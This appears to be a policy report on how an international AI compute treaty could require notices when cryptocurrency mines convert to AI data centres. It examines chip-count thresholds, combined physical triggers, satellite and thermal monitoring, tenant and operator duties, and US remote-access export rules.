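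For refreshes, however, any percentage threshold low enough to be useful would require a notice almost every time. Replacing B200s with the same number of Rubins increases computing capacity by about 250%. In the hall of 5,000 H100s, installing even one rack of 72 Rubins would require a notice. The rack provides 636 H100-equivalents and uses as much power as the 129 H100s it would replace, so the net increase is about 507 H100-equivalents, or 10%. At the site with 40,000 Rubins, adding 20 racks would require no notice, because the additional 12,700 or so H100-equivalents would increase capacity by only 3.6%.

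A fixed amount works the same way at every site, even a mine that starts from zero. American regulators have used fixed totals at very different scales. The November 2026 rule's limit is about 758 H100-equivalents, while a summary of the Diffusion Rule on JD Supra describes an exemption that required a certificate to be sent to the bureau in advance for shipments above a TPP of 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

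The objection to a fixed amount is that large operators would exceed it constantly. A company filling a 100 MW data centre might install more than 1,000 H100-equivalents every day. The treaty can avoid excessive reporting by letting one notice cover a whole building programme, with a maximum capacity and a completion date. The owner would report again only if the programme exceeded that capacity or ran past that date.

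The fixed amount is the best main rule, with the same-model rule as a safe harbour for repairs. Under the high-threshold agreement, 1,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable amount for registered sites. It is a fifth of the 5,000 used here for "several thousand", and it lets the owner of the example hall try out one rack of new chips, but not two, without giving notice. Under the low-threshold agreement, the amount would have to be close to 16 H100-equivalents, which two Rubins exceed. Since Scher and colleagues already require notice of chip transfers, one form should cover both the transfer and the site. Under either agreement, owners should measure growth from the declared baseline, so that small additions are counted together.

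This would not be a heavy burden for most owners. If 10,000 registered sites each replaced their chips every four years, the Technical Body would receive about 2,500 refresh notices a year, or ten each working day. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that its standard export application takes 29.7 minutes. A site notice might take several times as long, and the inventory behind it would take longer still. But registered owners would need that inventory anyway for their 90-day updates. The duty would be hardest for small companies with two or three new chips, because they may have no one assigned to keep such records.

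### Revising the unit when number formats change

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent in two ways, by 16-bit speed and by TPP. The two definitions give the same result for chips that run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, as the B200 does. The Rubin runs more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its H100-equivalent values under the two definitions differ by a factor of more than two.

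Three Rubins count as 12 H100-equivalents under the 16-bit definition, which is below the low threshold, but as 26.5 by their highest score. The treaty should use the highest TPP that a chip achieves at any bit length, as the American entry already does. Otherwise manufacturers could design chips that are slow in the official format but fast in the one that AI developers use.

Even a new chip's highest TPP may understate how quickly it can reach the treaty's training limits. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, but the draft counts both as full operations when measuring a training run. If developers can train with 4-bit numbers, a Rubin would use up the training allowance almost 18 times as fast as an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, although its TPP is only 8.84 times as high. The Technical Body should therefore review the unit whenever developers start training in a shorter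 format, as well as when a faster chip appears.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the Technical Body immediately change the size threshold for a covered cluster if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. They also say the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. At that level, a single Rubin would be a covered cluster, so the treaty would apply to individual workstations as well as data centres.

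Revising the unit also changes the figures in existing declarations. If the hall with 2,800 Rubins had declared 11,300 H100-equivalents under the 16-bit definition, a switch to the highest score would raise the total to 24,700 without any change to the chips. The Technical Body should recalculate every baseline on the day the new unit takes effect, and the treaty should state that a recalculation is not a notifiable change. To allow recalculation, declarations must list the model and quantity of the chips as well as the total. A site that the new unit puts over the threshold for the first time would still have to register within a fixed period.

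## Set the rule for cooling, power density and wiring

Chips usually arrive last at a converted mine, after the owner has spent months installing the wiring, cooling and network they need. Requiring notice at any of those earlier steps would give early warning and could also reveal standby capacity, but owners who continue mining install some of the same equipment.

### The steps of a retrofit

Construction costs indicate roughly how much has to change. ZeusBTC, a supplier to the mining industry, puts the cost of building an American mine at about $300,000 per megawatt. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb puts the shell of an AI data centre at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $12 million for the building, land and utility works together. At those rates, an 18 MW mine would cost about $5.4 million, and an AI shell of the same capacity would cost $144 million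 to $252 million. A price of $200 million for a hall that size would therefore be evidence against an owner's claim that it was for Bitcoin.

Conversion begins with removing the mining machines, but this is a weak trigger for notification because a mine that stays a mine also removes old machines whenever it buys a newer generation. Tully describes Gagnon's plan for Bitfarms as demolishing the mines, selling their chips and building new plants on the same sites. Core Scientific, however, converted its existing mining buildings at Denton, Texas, according to a state filing cited in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, so the argument in Everhem's *The Dangerous Myth of the Bitcoin to AI Data Center Pivot* that every serious conversion requires demolition and rebuilding is too strong. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* is more cautious, finding that a cooling retrofit often comes close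 to the cost and complexity of a new project.

The floor may also need strengthening. An NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs weighs about 1.4 tonnes and stands on less than a square metre, whereas a typical mining machine weighs about 15 kg and sits on light shelving. A shed with a thick concrete slab may carry the racks without strengthening, but a shipping container probably won't. Ordinary mines don't need stronger floors, but a mine that cools its machines in tanks of liquid may, because a full tank can weigh as much as an AI rack.

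The substation can stay as it is, but the owner has to replace most of the wiring between it and the computers. Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, reports that many mines have no standard server racks, while halls for current NVIDIA systems must supply at least 130 kW to each rack. Applied Digital, a miner in North Dakota, designed its first AI hall for more than 300 kW per rack and gave it two separate utility feeds. NVIDIA plans to ship racks drawing over 500 kW by the end of 2027. A site that keeps mining might replace a transformer or a switchboard, but it has little reason to pay for a second feed.

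The owner usually has to add backup power, since Smolaks found that most mines have no batteries, generators or fuel. The standard equipment is an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that runs the computers until diesel generators start. Applied Digital's hall will also store 1.36 million litres of chilled water to keep the chips cool during an outage. Miller reports that HIVE wants its Boden site to reach Tier III, an industry grade for sites where staff can repair any part of the power or cooling without switching off the computers.

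New backup equipment at a mine is therefore a strong sign of conversion, but its absence is only weak evidence that the mine has not been converted. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, reports that GPU clusters in countries with reliable grids often run without enough diesel generators for the full load. Operators keep batteries and generators for equipment, such as storage and networking, whose failure would lose data or stop the whole site.

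Liquid cooling comes next. Creative Strategies puts current GPU racks at 120 to 180 kW and the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 30 to 40 kW. CUDO Compute, a cloud company, gives 10 to 15 kW for air-cooled racks and 100 to 200 kW for racks with direct liquid cooling, in which coolant runs through metal plates attached to the chips. Liquid cooling requires the owner to install pipes and pumps indoors and chillers or cooling towers outdoors, though some mines also have this equipment.

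Cryptocurrency mines don't have the fast internal networks used for AI computing. A mining machine typically has one 100-megabit port. A standard H100 server has eight 400-gigabit ports, one per GPU, so each GPU has 4,000 times the network bandwidth of a mining machine. A hall with 5,000 H100s needs thousands of fibre cables and several layers of switches, and a miner would gain nothing from buying them.

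Racks and servers arrive last. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia where one building received its completion filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers and expected the building to start operating in late December, adding about 23,000 H100-equivalents. On that estimate, a notice due when a hall is finished would give inspectors about three months to act, compared with the 14 days in Scher and colleagues' transfer rule.

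### Cooled mines and air-cooled AI halls

If liquid cooling alone triggered the duty to notify, the treaty body would receive notices from mines that have nothing to do with AI. Some miners buy ASICs with built-in water cooling, and others use immersion, lowering the machines into tanks of a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Both methods let the chips run faster and keep out dust. ZeusBTC describes a water-cooled mine as only slightly more expensive to build than an air-cooled one. In 2021 the mining company Riot announced 200 MW of immersion cooling at Rockdale, Texas. A building like that has as much liquid cooling as a large AI hall, even though its machines count as zero H100-equivalents.

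The same trigger would miss AI halls that use air cooling. Many H100 servers are cooled by fans. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less viable as racks draw more power. Liquid cooling should therefore become a better sign of AI over time, at least for new hardware, but a hall filled with five thousand used H100s would still be air-cooled.

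An inspector can settle the question by checking what the pipes are connected to, but only in a working hall. A standby rule exists for empty halls, where the pipes are not connected to anything yet.

### Why rack density misleads

Like a test for pipes, a limit on kilowatts per rack would catch some sites that don't do AI computing and miss some that do, even though it looks more precise. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, sells a water-cooled model that fits in a standard rack and draws about 11 kW. Twelve of them in one rack would draw more than 130 kW, about the same as NVIDIA's 72-GPU system.

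An owner could avoid a limit on power per rack by spreading AI servers across more racks. A server with eight H100s needs about 11 kW, including its cooling. If the treaty required a notice at 30 kW per rack, an owner could put two servers in each rack and house 5,000 H100s in 313 racks without reaching the limit. This would take more floor space and longer cables, but a former mine or factory usually has space to spare.

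Newer chips make the loophole larger. 2CRSi sells an eight-Rubin machine that draws roughly 24 kW and provides about 71 H100-equivalents. A hundred racks with one of these machines each would hold about 7,100 H100-equivalents, enough to count as a large cluster under the high-threshold agreement, but no rack would reach 30 kW.

Owners could also choose a favourable way of counting. Take a hall with ten racks at 130 kW and ninety racks of storage and network equipment at 5 kW. The average is:

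(10 × 130 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 17.5 kW

That average is close to the ordinary air-cooled range, although most of the power goes to ten racks of AI chips. Leaving some racks empty would lower it further. Mines that use shelves instead of racks have no agreed unit to count.

If a treaty uses power density at all, it should define density as the highest load that the wiring and cooling can support at any one rack position. That figure is in the design documents, and the owner cannot lower it by adding empty racks. It is useful for deciding which halls to visit first. The total power available to AI equipment is a better main trigger, because spreading the servers out does not change it.

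### A combined test

Liquid cooling, a fast internal network and backup power are each unreliable signs of AI computing on their own, but cryptocurrency mines seldom have more than one of them. The table shows what different types of site usually have.

| Site | Liquid cooling | Fast internal network | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled mine | No | No | No |
| Water-cooled or immersion mine | Yes | No | No |
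| Hall for Rubin racks | Yes | Yes | Full or partial |
| Air-cooled hall for H100s | No | Yes | Full or partial |
| Ordinary cloud data centre | Seldom | Yes | Full |
| Scientific supercomputer | Usually | Yes | Partial |

A rule requiring all three features would exclude both kinds of mine, but it would also miss the air-cooled AI hall, and an owner could avoid it by leaving out the backup power. Requiring any two works better because it covers both AI halls, even if the Rubin hall lacks one feature, and still excludes the mines.

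This rule also covers cloud data centres and supercomputers. That overreach is tolerable when operators only have to fill in a form and the equipment isn't banned. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and makes states remove a weapons plant's distinctive building features. Many of these cloud and supercomputing sites hold some AI chips anyway, and the treaty could let those without any file once and report again only if the hall changes.

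The network separates AI from mining most cleanly, but it is not reliable enough to use alone. Much of the cabling goes in late, some of it arrives inside the racks, and a hall that only runs finished models may need less of it. Scher and Thiergart describe making chips suitable for generating text but not for large training runs by giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and only a slow connection to anything outside. A hall designed like this could serve many users with very little cabling between groups. Liquid cooling and backup power would still bring it under a two-feature rule.

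The treaty should count as backup power only equipment that can keep the computers running during an outage, not a battery that merely shares the site's substation. Some miners install large batteries to trade electricity with the grid, and a water-cooled mine with such a battery would otherwise appear to have two features, water cooling and backup power.

The rule also needs a minimum size. Rubins provide about 3.5 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, so 2,000 H100-equivalents need only about 570 kW. A high-threshold agreement that starts at 2,000 H100-equivalents could therefore require a notice when a hall has two of the features and at least 500 kW available for computers other than listed mining ASICs. A 1 MW exemption would have been safe for B200s but is already too high for Rubins.

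Under the low-threshold agreement, the main trigger cannot be a physical one, because an owner can cross the threshold with one server and no building work. The 500 kW rule would still be useful for revealing large empty halls, but only the chip rule would cover small clusters.

An owner could try to stay just short of two features by leaving out the last pumps or network switches until the chips were ready to ship. The treaty could prevent this by counting a feature as present if the owner could complete it within 90 days, the same period suggested earlier for measuring how quickly a standby hall could start. Inspectors would have to judge whether the owner could finish in that time, and they could often tell from supply contracts. Chillers can take many months to arrive, so an owner who could finish in 90 days has probably ordered them already.

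### What satellites can see

Inspectors would want to check notices and look for unreported conversions without visiting every cryptocurrency mine. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in overhead images by a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. A mine already has a substation, and a water-cooled mine may also have the cooling units. Backup generators may therefore be the only one of these signs that distinguishes a converted mine, and some AI operators are cutting back on them.

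Pictures do give a fair estimate of a site's size. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a hall estimated at 18 MW probably has an IT power between 13 and 25 MW. Estimates of a unit's cooling capacity from manufacturers' specifications can be wrong by up to a factor of two.

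Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI's model once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is impossible for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

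Cooling can also indicate what kind of computing a building is for, but only when the alternative produces much less heat. Epoch AI judged that two zones of the Horinger campus had enough cooling for AI and that a third did not. The comparison was probably with ordinary cloud computing. Cooling would not distinguish AI from mining, because a megawatt of either produces the same amount of heat. The same calculation at an immersion-cooled mine would give a good estimate of its mining capacity but no information about AI.

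Satellites are best at tracking construction on open ground. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite pictures of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with its developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also show where the racks will stand. Satellites can't see any of this when a converted mine keeps its old building, because the roof is already in place.

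Equipment added outdoors remains visible from above. In 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, which occupies a former factory, when the available permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. They could also have been counted from satellite images, but the count revealed a breach only because there was a permitted number to compare it with. A declared baseline would provide such a number at a mine.

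### Heat and electricity at a site that already runs hot

Thermal images have been promoted as a way to see whether a data centre is working. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company, released one of a Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, at a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel. Heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active, but it would look much the same if the computers were training a language model. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot's facility in the town draws 700 MW. The image was not recent, since the satellite took it before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. A replacement satellite went into orbit in March 2026.

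SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* presents heat as proof that a site has gone from construction to operation. That is plausible for a new building, which starts cold, but a Bitcoin mine is already hot before conversion. It cools while contractors strip it, then heats up again. Several cold months followed by new heat would be a good reason for a visit, but some mines also shut for months when the price of Bitcoin falls. If the owner converts one building at a time, the site as a whole never goes cold.

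Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. This makes sense for a warehouse, where a large heat source is out of place, but at a mine it is expected, so nobody needs to mask it. Even at other sites, they note, a builder could hide the heat by putting the computers underground or pumping it into a large body of water.

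The Helios site in Texas, which the mining company Galaxy is converting for CoreWeave, shows both the use and the limits of these methods. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* estimates that the site has 132 MW of IT power and 160,000 H100-equivalents. Despite this size, SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, admits that its change-detection software had less to flag there than at a new site, because the buildings and power connection already existed. On 31 July 2026, a drone's thermal camera showed the heat exchangers of the first hall running, four months before the start date in a commercial database. This was useful confirmation rather than a discovery, because Galaxy had already announced that the hall was in service and SynMax knew where to send the drone.

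Electricity records, like thermal images, can fail to distinguish a data centre from other heavy industry. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's load as typically high and flat, with little difference between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and many mines have the same pattern. Meter data are slightly more informative than a thermal image because they can show that a mine has stopped switching off when power is expensive, which may mean its business has changed. This evidence is lost if the owner generates power on site.

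### Small conversions and the value of paperwork

A new cooling tower on a small building is one of the better visual clues of AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of bigger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s may have no cooling tower, because its owner can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket.

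The satellite test behind the 10 MW limit for reliable detection missed sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether satellites would detect a 7 MW hall with 5,000 H100s. The test also measured sites by power, and each megawatt now supports more computing. At the Rubin's score, a 3.2 MW hall could hold about 11,000 H100-equivalents and a 10 MW hall about 35,000.

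The test did not involve owners who were trying to hide their sites. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data centre is easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, because deliveries and staff attract no attention and there is little construction to see. A former mine also has a power supply that needs no explanation.

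Public tracking also leaves large gaps even when nobody is trying to hide a site. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW may be missing. Timing is also uncertain because analysts need high-resolution images to count fans, and Epoch AI describes these as sporadic. Low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods of verification.

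Even a very large conversion can be easier to track through documents than through satellite images. The Denton site now has 262 MW of IT power and about 253,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI had only two high-resolution images of it by July 2026. Epoch AI dates the start of the conversion to November 2024 from a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, and it relied on an earnings call as well as imagery to establish that all seven buildings were running.

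Permit applications could give a treaty body similar evidence before the work begins. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and a mine without generators has no reason to apply for one. An application from a mine would therefore be an early and specific sign that it is preparing for customers who cannot tolerate outages. The treaty could require each state to pass on applications for large generators or new cooling plant at registered mines, at no extra cost to the owners. This requirement would work less well where local authorities keep poor records, and owners who installed no generators would not appear in those records.

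## Set the rule for new tenants and operators

A mine's owner may sign an AI tenant before applying for a generator permit or ordering a chiller. A duty to report that agreement could give inspectors early notice of a conversion. But tenants change for reasons unrelated to computing capacity, and the tenant may be only one of several companies with a stake in the same hall.

### The roles at a hosted site

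Up to five parties can share responsibility for one group of chips.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually knows about the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The land and sometimes the building | Very little |
| Site operator | Power, cooling and access to the halls | When they arrive and how much power they draw |
| Tenant | The hall it leases and the equipment inside | Model, quantity and wiring |
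| Chip owner | Sale and removal of the chips | Model and quantity |
| Remote customer | The software it runs on rented chips | Model, but often not the address |

One company can fill several of these roles, but they can also be divided among companies. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that, in January 2025, American regulators split an approval scheme for foreign data centres in two because different companies may own the building, guard it, own the computers, manage their cybersecurity and use them.

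Many changes affect only who owns or runs a site and its chips. If an investment fund buys the land under a hall of 5,000 H100s, or a bank buys the chips and rents them back to the same tenant, the hall can still do what it did before. The treaty's register needs the new name, but inspectors have no reason to visit. A new tenant does change what the site can do if it brings its own chips or rewires the hall so that separate groups of chips can work as one cluster.

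Remote customers are harder to classify. A cloud company might rent its 5,000 H100s to a thousand small businesses one week and to a single AI developer the next. The site's capacity stays the same, but under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, the single developer could finish a prohibited training run in 2.3 days. A site notice would not work here, because the run could end before anyone read it. Monitoring for this kind of change is part of what Baker and colleagues describe as checking that the use of known data centres is accounted for.

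### Hyperscale Data's Michigan site

A tenant can appear before a site is ready for AI computing. Hyperscale Data, a listed company that mined Bitcoin at a site in Michigan, agreed to prepare the site for a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. In its announcement, Hyperscale Data (2026) reports that the customer inspected the site and that engineering design and equipment procurement moved forward. The two companies then agreed to stop mining immediately, and every mining machine was off by 1 September 2026, although the site was not yet ready for the customer's AI equipment.

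A rule based on chips would not have required notice by that date. Satellite images alone could not have shown why the site had gone cold. The agreement explained the shutdown and showed the size of what would follow. It covers 20 MW, enough for about 14,000 H100s or, with Rubins, about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

Revenue will reach the headline figure of $1.2 billion only if the customer extends the initial ten-year term twice, by five years each time. The customer can also claim another 32 MW during the first two years, which would raise the expected total above $3 billion over the maximum term. Hyperscale has a reason to emphasise the larger sums, because its shares had lost more than 76% of their value in 2026, according to The Block's *Hyperscale Data shares hit all-time low* (2026).

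Hyperscale also hopes to expand the site to about 340 MW, but warns that this may never happen. A useful notice would separate the 20 MW that is agreed, the 32 MW that is optional and the rest, which is only planned.

### What inspectors gain from a tenant agreement

A signed agreement is much less vague than an intention. It has a date, named parties and a stated amount of power, so an owner can hardly dispute that it exists. It also identifies the company that will bring the chips, which is best able to answer questions about them. If the tenant or landlord is a listed company, inspectors can often check the notice against a public announcement.

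The first drawback of requiring a notice for every new tenant is the volume that turnover would create. If 10,000 registered sites each had ten tenants on five-year agreements, the rule would produce 20,000 notices a year, eight times the 2,500 estimated for chip refreshes. Many of these tenant notices would concern one company replacing another of the same size.

Tenants also have secrets to protect. Hyperscale describes its customer only as a "California-based neocloud provider", and a rival could learn a lot from a public register of who had leased how much power and where. Baker and colleagues mainly want to protect models, data and code, and a site notice doesn't need to include any of these. But they warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate it in a few hands. The notice should therefore go to the national authority in confidence and omit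 the rent.

Subletting limits what the notice can reveal about the eventual users. A neocloud's business is renting its chips to other companies, so even a complete copy of the Michigan agreement might not identify anyone who will train a model there.

The most serious objection is that a site can convert without a tenant. Keel had cleared its American mines and started building at Moses Lake before it signed a lease. A miner that buys AI chips and rents out computing time may never sign one. A trigger based on new tenants can therefore only supplement the triggers for finished halls and chips.

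A rule that covered only "leases" would leave another gap, because the Michigan contract is a master services agreement, which sets general terms for services the parties will supply over time. A treaty should cover any agreement that gives another party power or space for computers, whatever its title.

### Three versions of the rule

A treaty could require a notice for every new tenant, only for tenants above a computing threshold, or only when control of the chips changes. "Control" means the ability to move the chips, connect them to others and decide who may use them. The parties must be able to apply a computing threshold before they know which chips will arrive. Agreements with tenants usually state electrical power, so the table uses 500 kW for computers other than listed mining ASICs, the same figure as the rule for finished halls.

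| Event | Every new tenant | New tenants with at least 500 kW | Change in control of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale signs the Michigan agreement | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Its customer claims the extra 32 MW | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| A small firm rents one 15 kW rack for its own server | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| A new tenant takes over a hall and its 5,000 H100s | Notice | Notice | Notice |
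| A bank buys the 5,000 H100s and rents them back | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| One remote customer rents all 5,000 for six months | No notice | No notice | No notice |

Requiring a notice for every tenant adds little except reports about single racks. Requiring one when someone new takes control of the chips avoids those reports and also covers controllers who aren't tenants, such as a lender that repossesses the chips. But this rule can't give early warning, because there is nothing to control until the chips arrive.

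The power threshold works best for the high-threshold agreement, but it needs one correction. None of the three versions covers the Michigan tenant's increase from 20 MW to 52 MW, because the tenant would not be new. The treaty should therefore require a notice for any new or amended agreement that gives a party at least 500 kW more than it last declared. The first notice should list any options, and the operator should report again when the tenant uses one.

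When control of chips changes but the chips stay where they are, only the register needs updating. Inspectors must know whom to ask for access, but the change is a poor reason for a new inspection. The six-month remote customer should be handled separately under the high-threshold agreement, which would cover use on that scale. The cloud company should report that customer in its declarations of computing use.

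Under the low-threshold agreement, the operator can't use power draw to tell which tenants to report, since two Rubin chips are enough to cross the threshold. It would instead have to ask every tenant whether it will bring AI chips, and report those whose chips would take the site or a cluster over the threshold. The operator could add this question to its standard contract at little cost.

### The American rule on remote access

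Until November 2026, American export law placed few restrictions on who could rent computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a foreign data centre could therefore let a company remotely use chips that an exporter would have needed a licence to ship to that company.

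The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. This interim final rule has been binding since 19 November, while the bureau takes comments. Morrison Foerster reports that they are due by 19 January 2027. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Eighty-six Rubin GPUs, little more than one rack, would exceed its threshold of about 758 H100-equivalents.

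The part closest to a change-of-use rule covers foreign data centres that start supplying covered companies only after the chips are delivered. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export. The duty therefore passes with the chips when they change hands, and an AI treaty should copy this.

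The rule also counts computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected by a network that lets them share work as a single system. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the rule by renting a small amount at each of several sites. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar test based on the speed of the links.

Two other features, the nationality test and the exemption for commercial recommender systems, would suit a treaty less well. Under the nationality test, if a Chinese group buys an existing customer of a data centre in another country, the data centre may need a licence even though no chip has moved and the customer runs the same software. That makes sense for a rule meant to keep computing from particular countries, but a treaty that limits computing everywhere would only have to require the new owner's name. The exemption covers systems that online shops and social media companies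 use to choose what to show people. Chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so a similar exemption in a treaty would depend on continuous checks of what the chips were doing.

Data centres that already supplied covered companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. A treaty could avoid that dispute by having operators list existing tenants in their first declared baseline, without treating those tenants' presence as a breach.

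Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled chips directly instead of through the transfer of the hardware. The bill had passed the House but was not law when the law firm Latham & Watkins analysed it in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

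Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who is buying its service. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one for American cloud companies, which would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI reporting duty in January 2025, before the department had adopted the proposal. A treaty drafter can borrow from the proposal's text but should not cite it as existing law.

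Export licences have imposed narrower checks on some data centres. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers. The exporter must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users from Macau and seven countries, including China and Russia. A scheme that began in October 2024 offered foreign data centres advance approval to receive chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that applicants might have to supply detailed information about their customers.

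These checks identify customers but would not reveal a conversion. A provider could verify every customer while tripling the number of chips in the hall, and an empty hall has no customers to verify. The checks are useful when a remote customer rents thousands of chips, because the provider would already have the customer's name, which inspectors would need.

### Who should file the notice

The November rule's wording, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", is broad enough to close an obvious loophole. In a rule on site notices, however, it would let each party assume that another had filed. A 2025 American authorisation for foreign data centres was simpler because, according to *New BIS License Types*, the applicant had to be an operator that owned its computing capacity. That requirement would not work in Michigan, where the customer is to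 supply the AI equipment.

The site operator is the best choice to file the notification. It signs the agreement or sees its effects, controls the power supply and has to admit deliveries. A landowner may know nothing about the equipment, and the chips' owner may be a foreign bank. But the operator may not know exactly which chips the tenant has, so the tenant should have a legal duty to supply the model and quantity. A tenant that wants to keep these details from its landlord could send them directly to the national authority under the notification's reference number.

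The treaty has to define "operator". In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that temporarily allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to go on using certain chips, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it did not define the phrase. A workable definition is the company that can cut the power to a hall and decide who enters it. At the Michigan site this would probably be Sentinum, the Hyperscale subsidiary that owns and operates the data centre. Hyperscale plans to part with another subsidiary, Ault Capital Group, in 2027, and under this definition that change would need no notice.

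A site leased as bare powered land has no data hall to operate when the lease is signed, so the landowner should file the first notice. The tenant should take over the duty when it starts building. If two companies both meet the definition of operator, they should name one of them in the declared baseline, and both should be liable until they do.

An operator should also have to ask what a tenant will install. If it were liable only for what it knew, it could avoid liability by not asking. The November rule deals with this by requiring data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. An operator that asked and received a false answer should have a defence, and the tenant should bear the penalty.

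Under this allocation, Genesis Digital Assets, or whichever subsidiary runs the site, would have to file when it signs an AI tenant for at least 500 kW at any of the 15 mining facilities. SWI's 38.3% stake would not by itself make SWI the operator of those facilities.

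## Set the rule for sites that mine and host AI at once

An operator that signs an AI tenant seldom stops mining everywhere at once. For months or years it may run a mixed site, where AI computing and mining share land, buildings or a power supply. A percentage threshold, such as requiring a report once AI takes up more than a tenth of capacity, would be a poor rule for these sites. The result would depend on how the operator measures capacity, and even a small share of a large mine is a lot of computing.

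### How mining and AI share a site

Riot's campus at Rockdale, Texas, has a 700 MW grid connection. The company intends to convert all 700 MW for data-centre tenants over time, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Riot delivered the first 5 MW to its first tenant, the AI chip designer AMD, in January 2026, its chief executive told analysts (MarketBeat, *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By August, Riot had completed 25 MW for AMD, was building another 25 MW and had leased 191 MW to an unnamed AI lab (Riot Platforms, 2026).

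| Date | Total capacity delivered to tenants | Share of the 700 MW connection |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 MW | 0.7% |
| June 2026 | 25 MW | 3.6% |
| November 2026 (planned) | 35 MW | 5.0% |
| May 2027 (planned) | 50 MW | 7.1% |
| December 2027 (planned) | 146 MW | 20.9% |
| June 2028 (planned) | 241 MW | 34.4% |

These shares are slightly too low because Riot states its leases in "critical IT" megawatts, which cover the computers but not their cooling, while the 700 MW connection supplies the whole site. If cooling and electrical losses added 25% to the computers' load, the 241 MW would become about 301 MW, or 43% of the connection.

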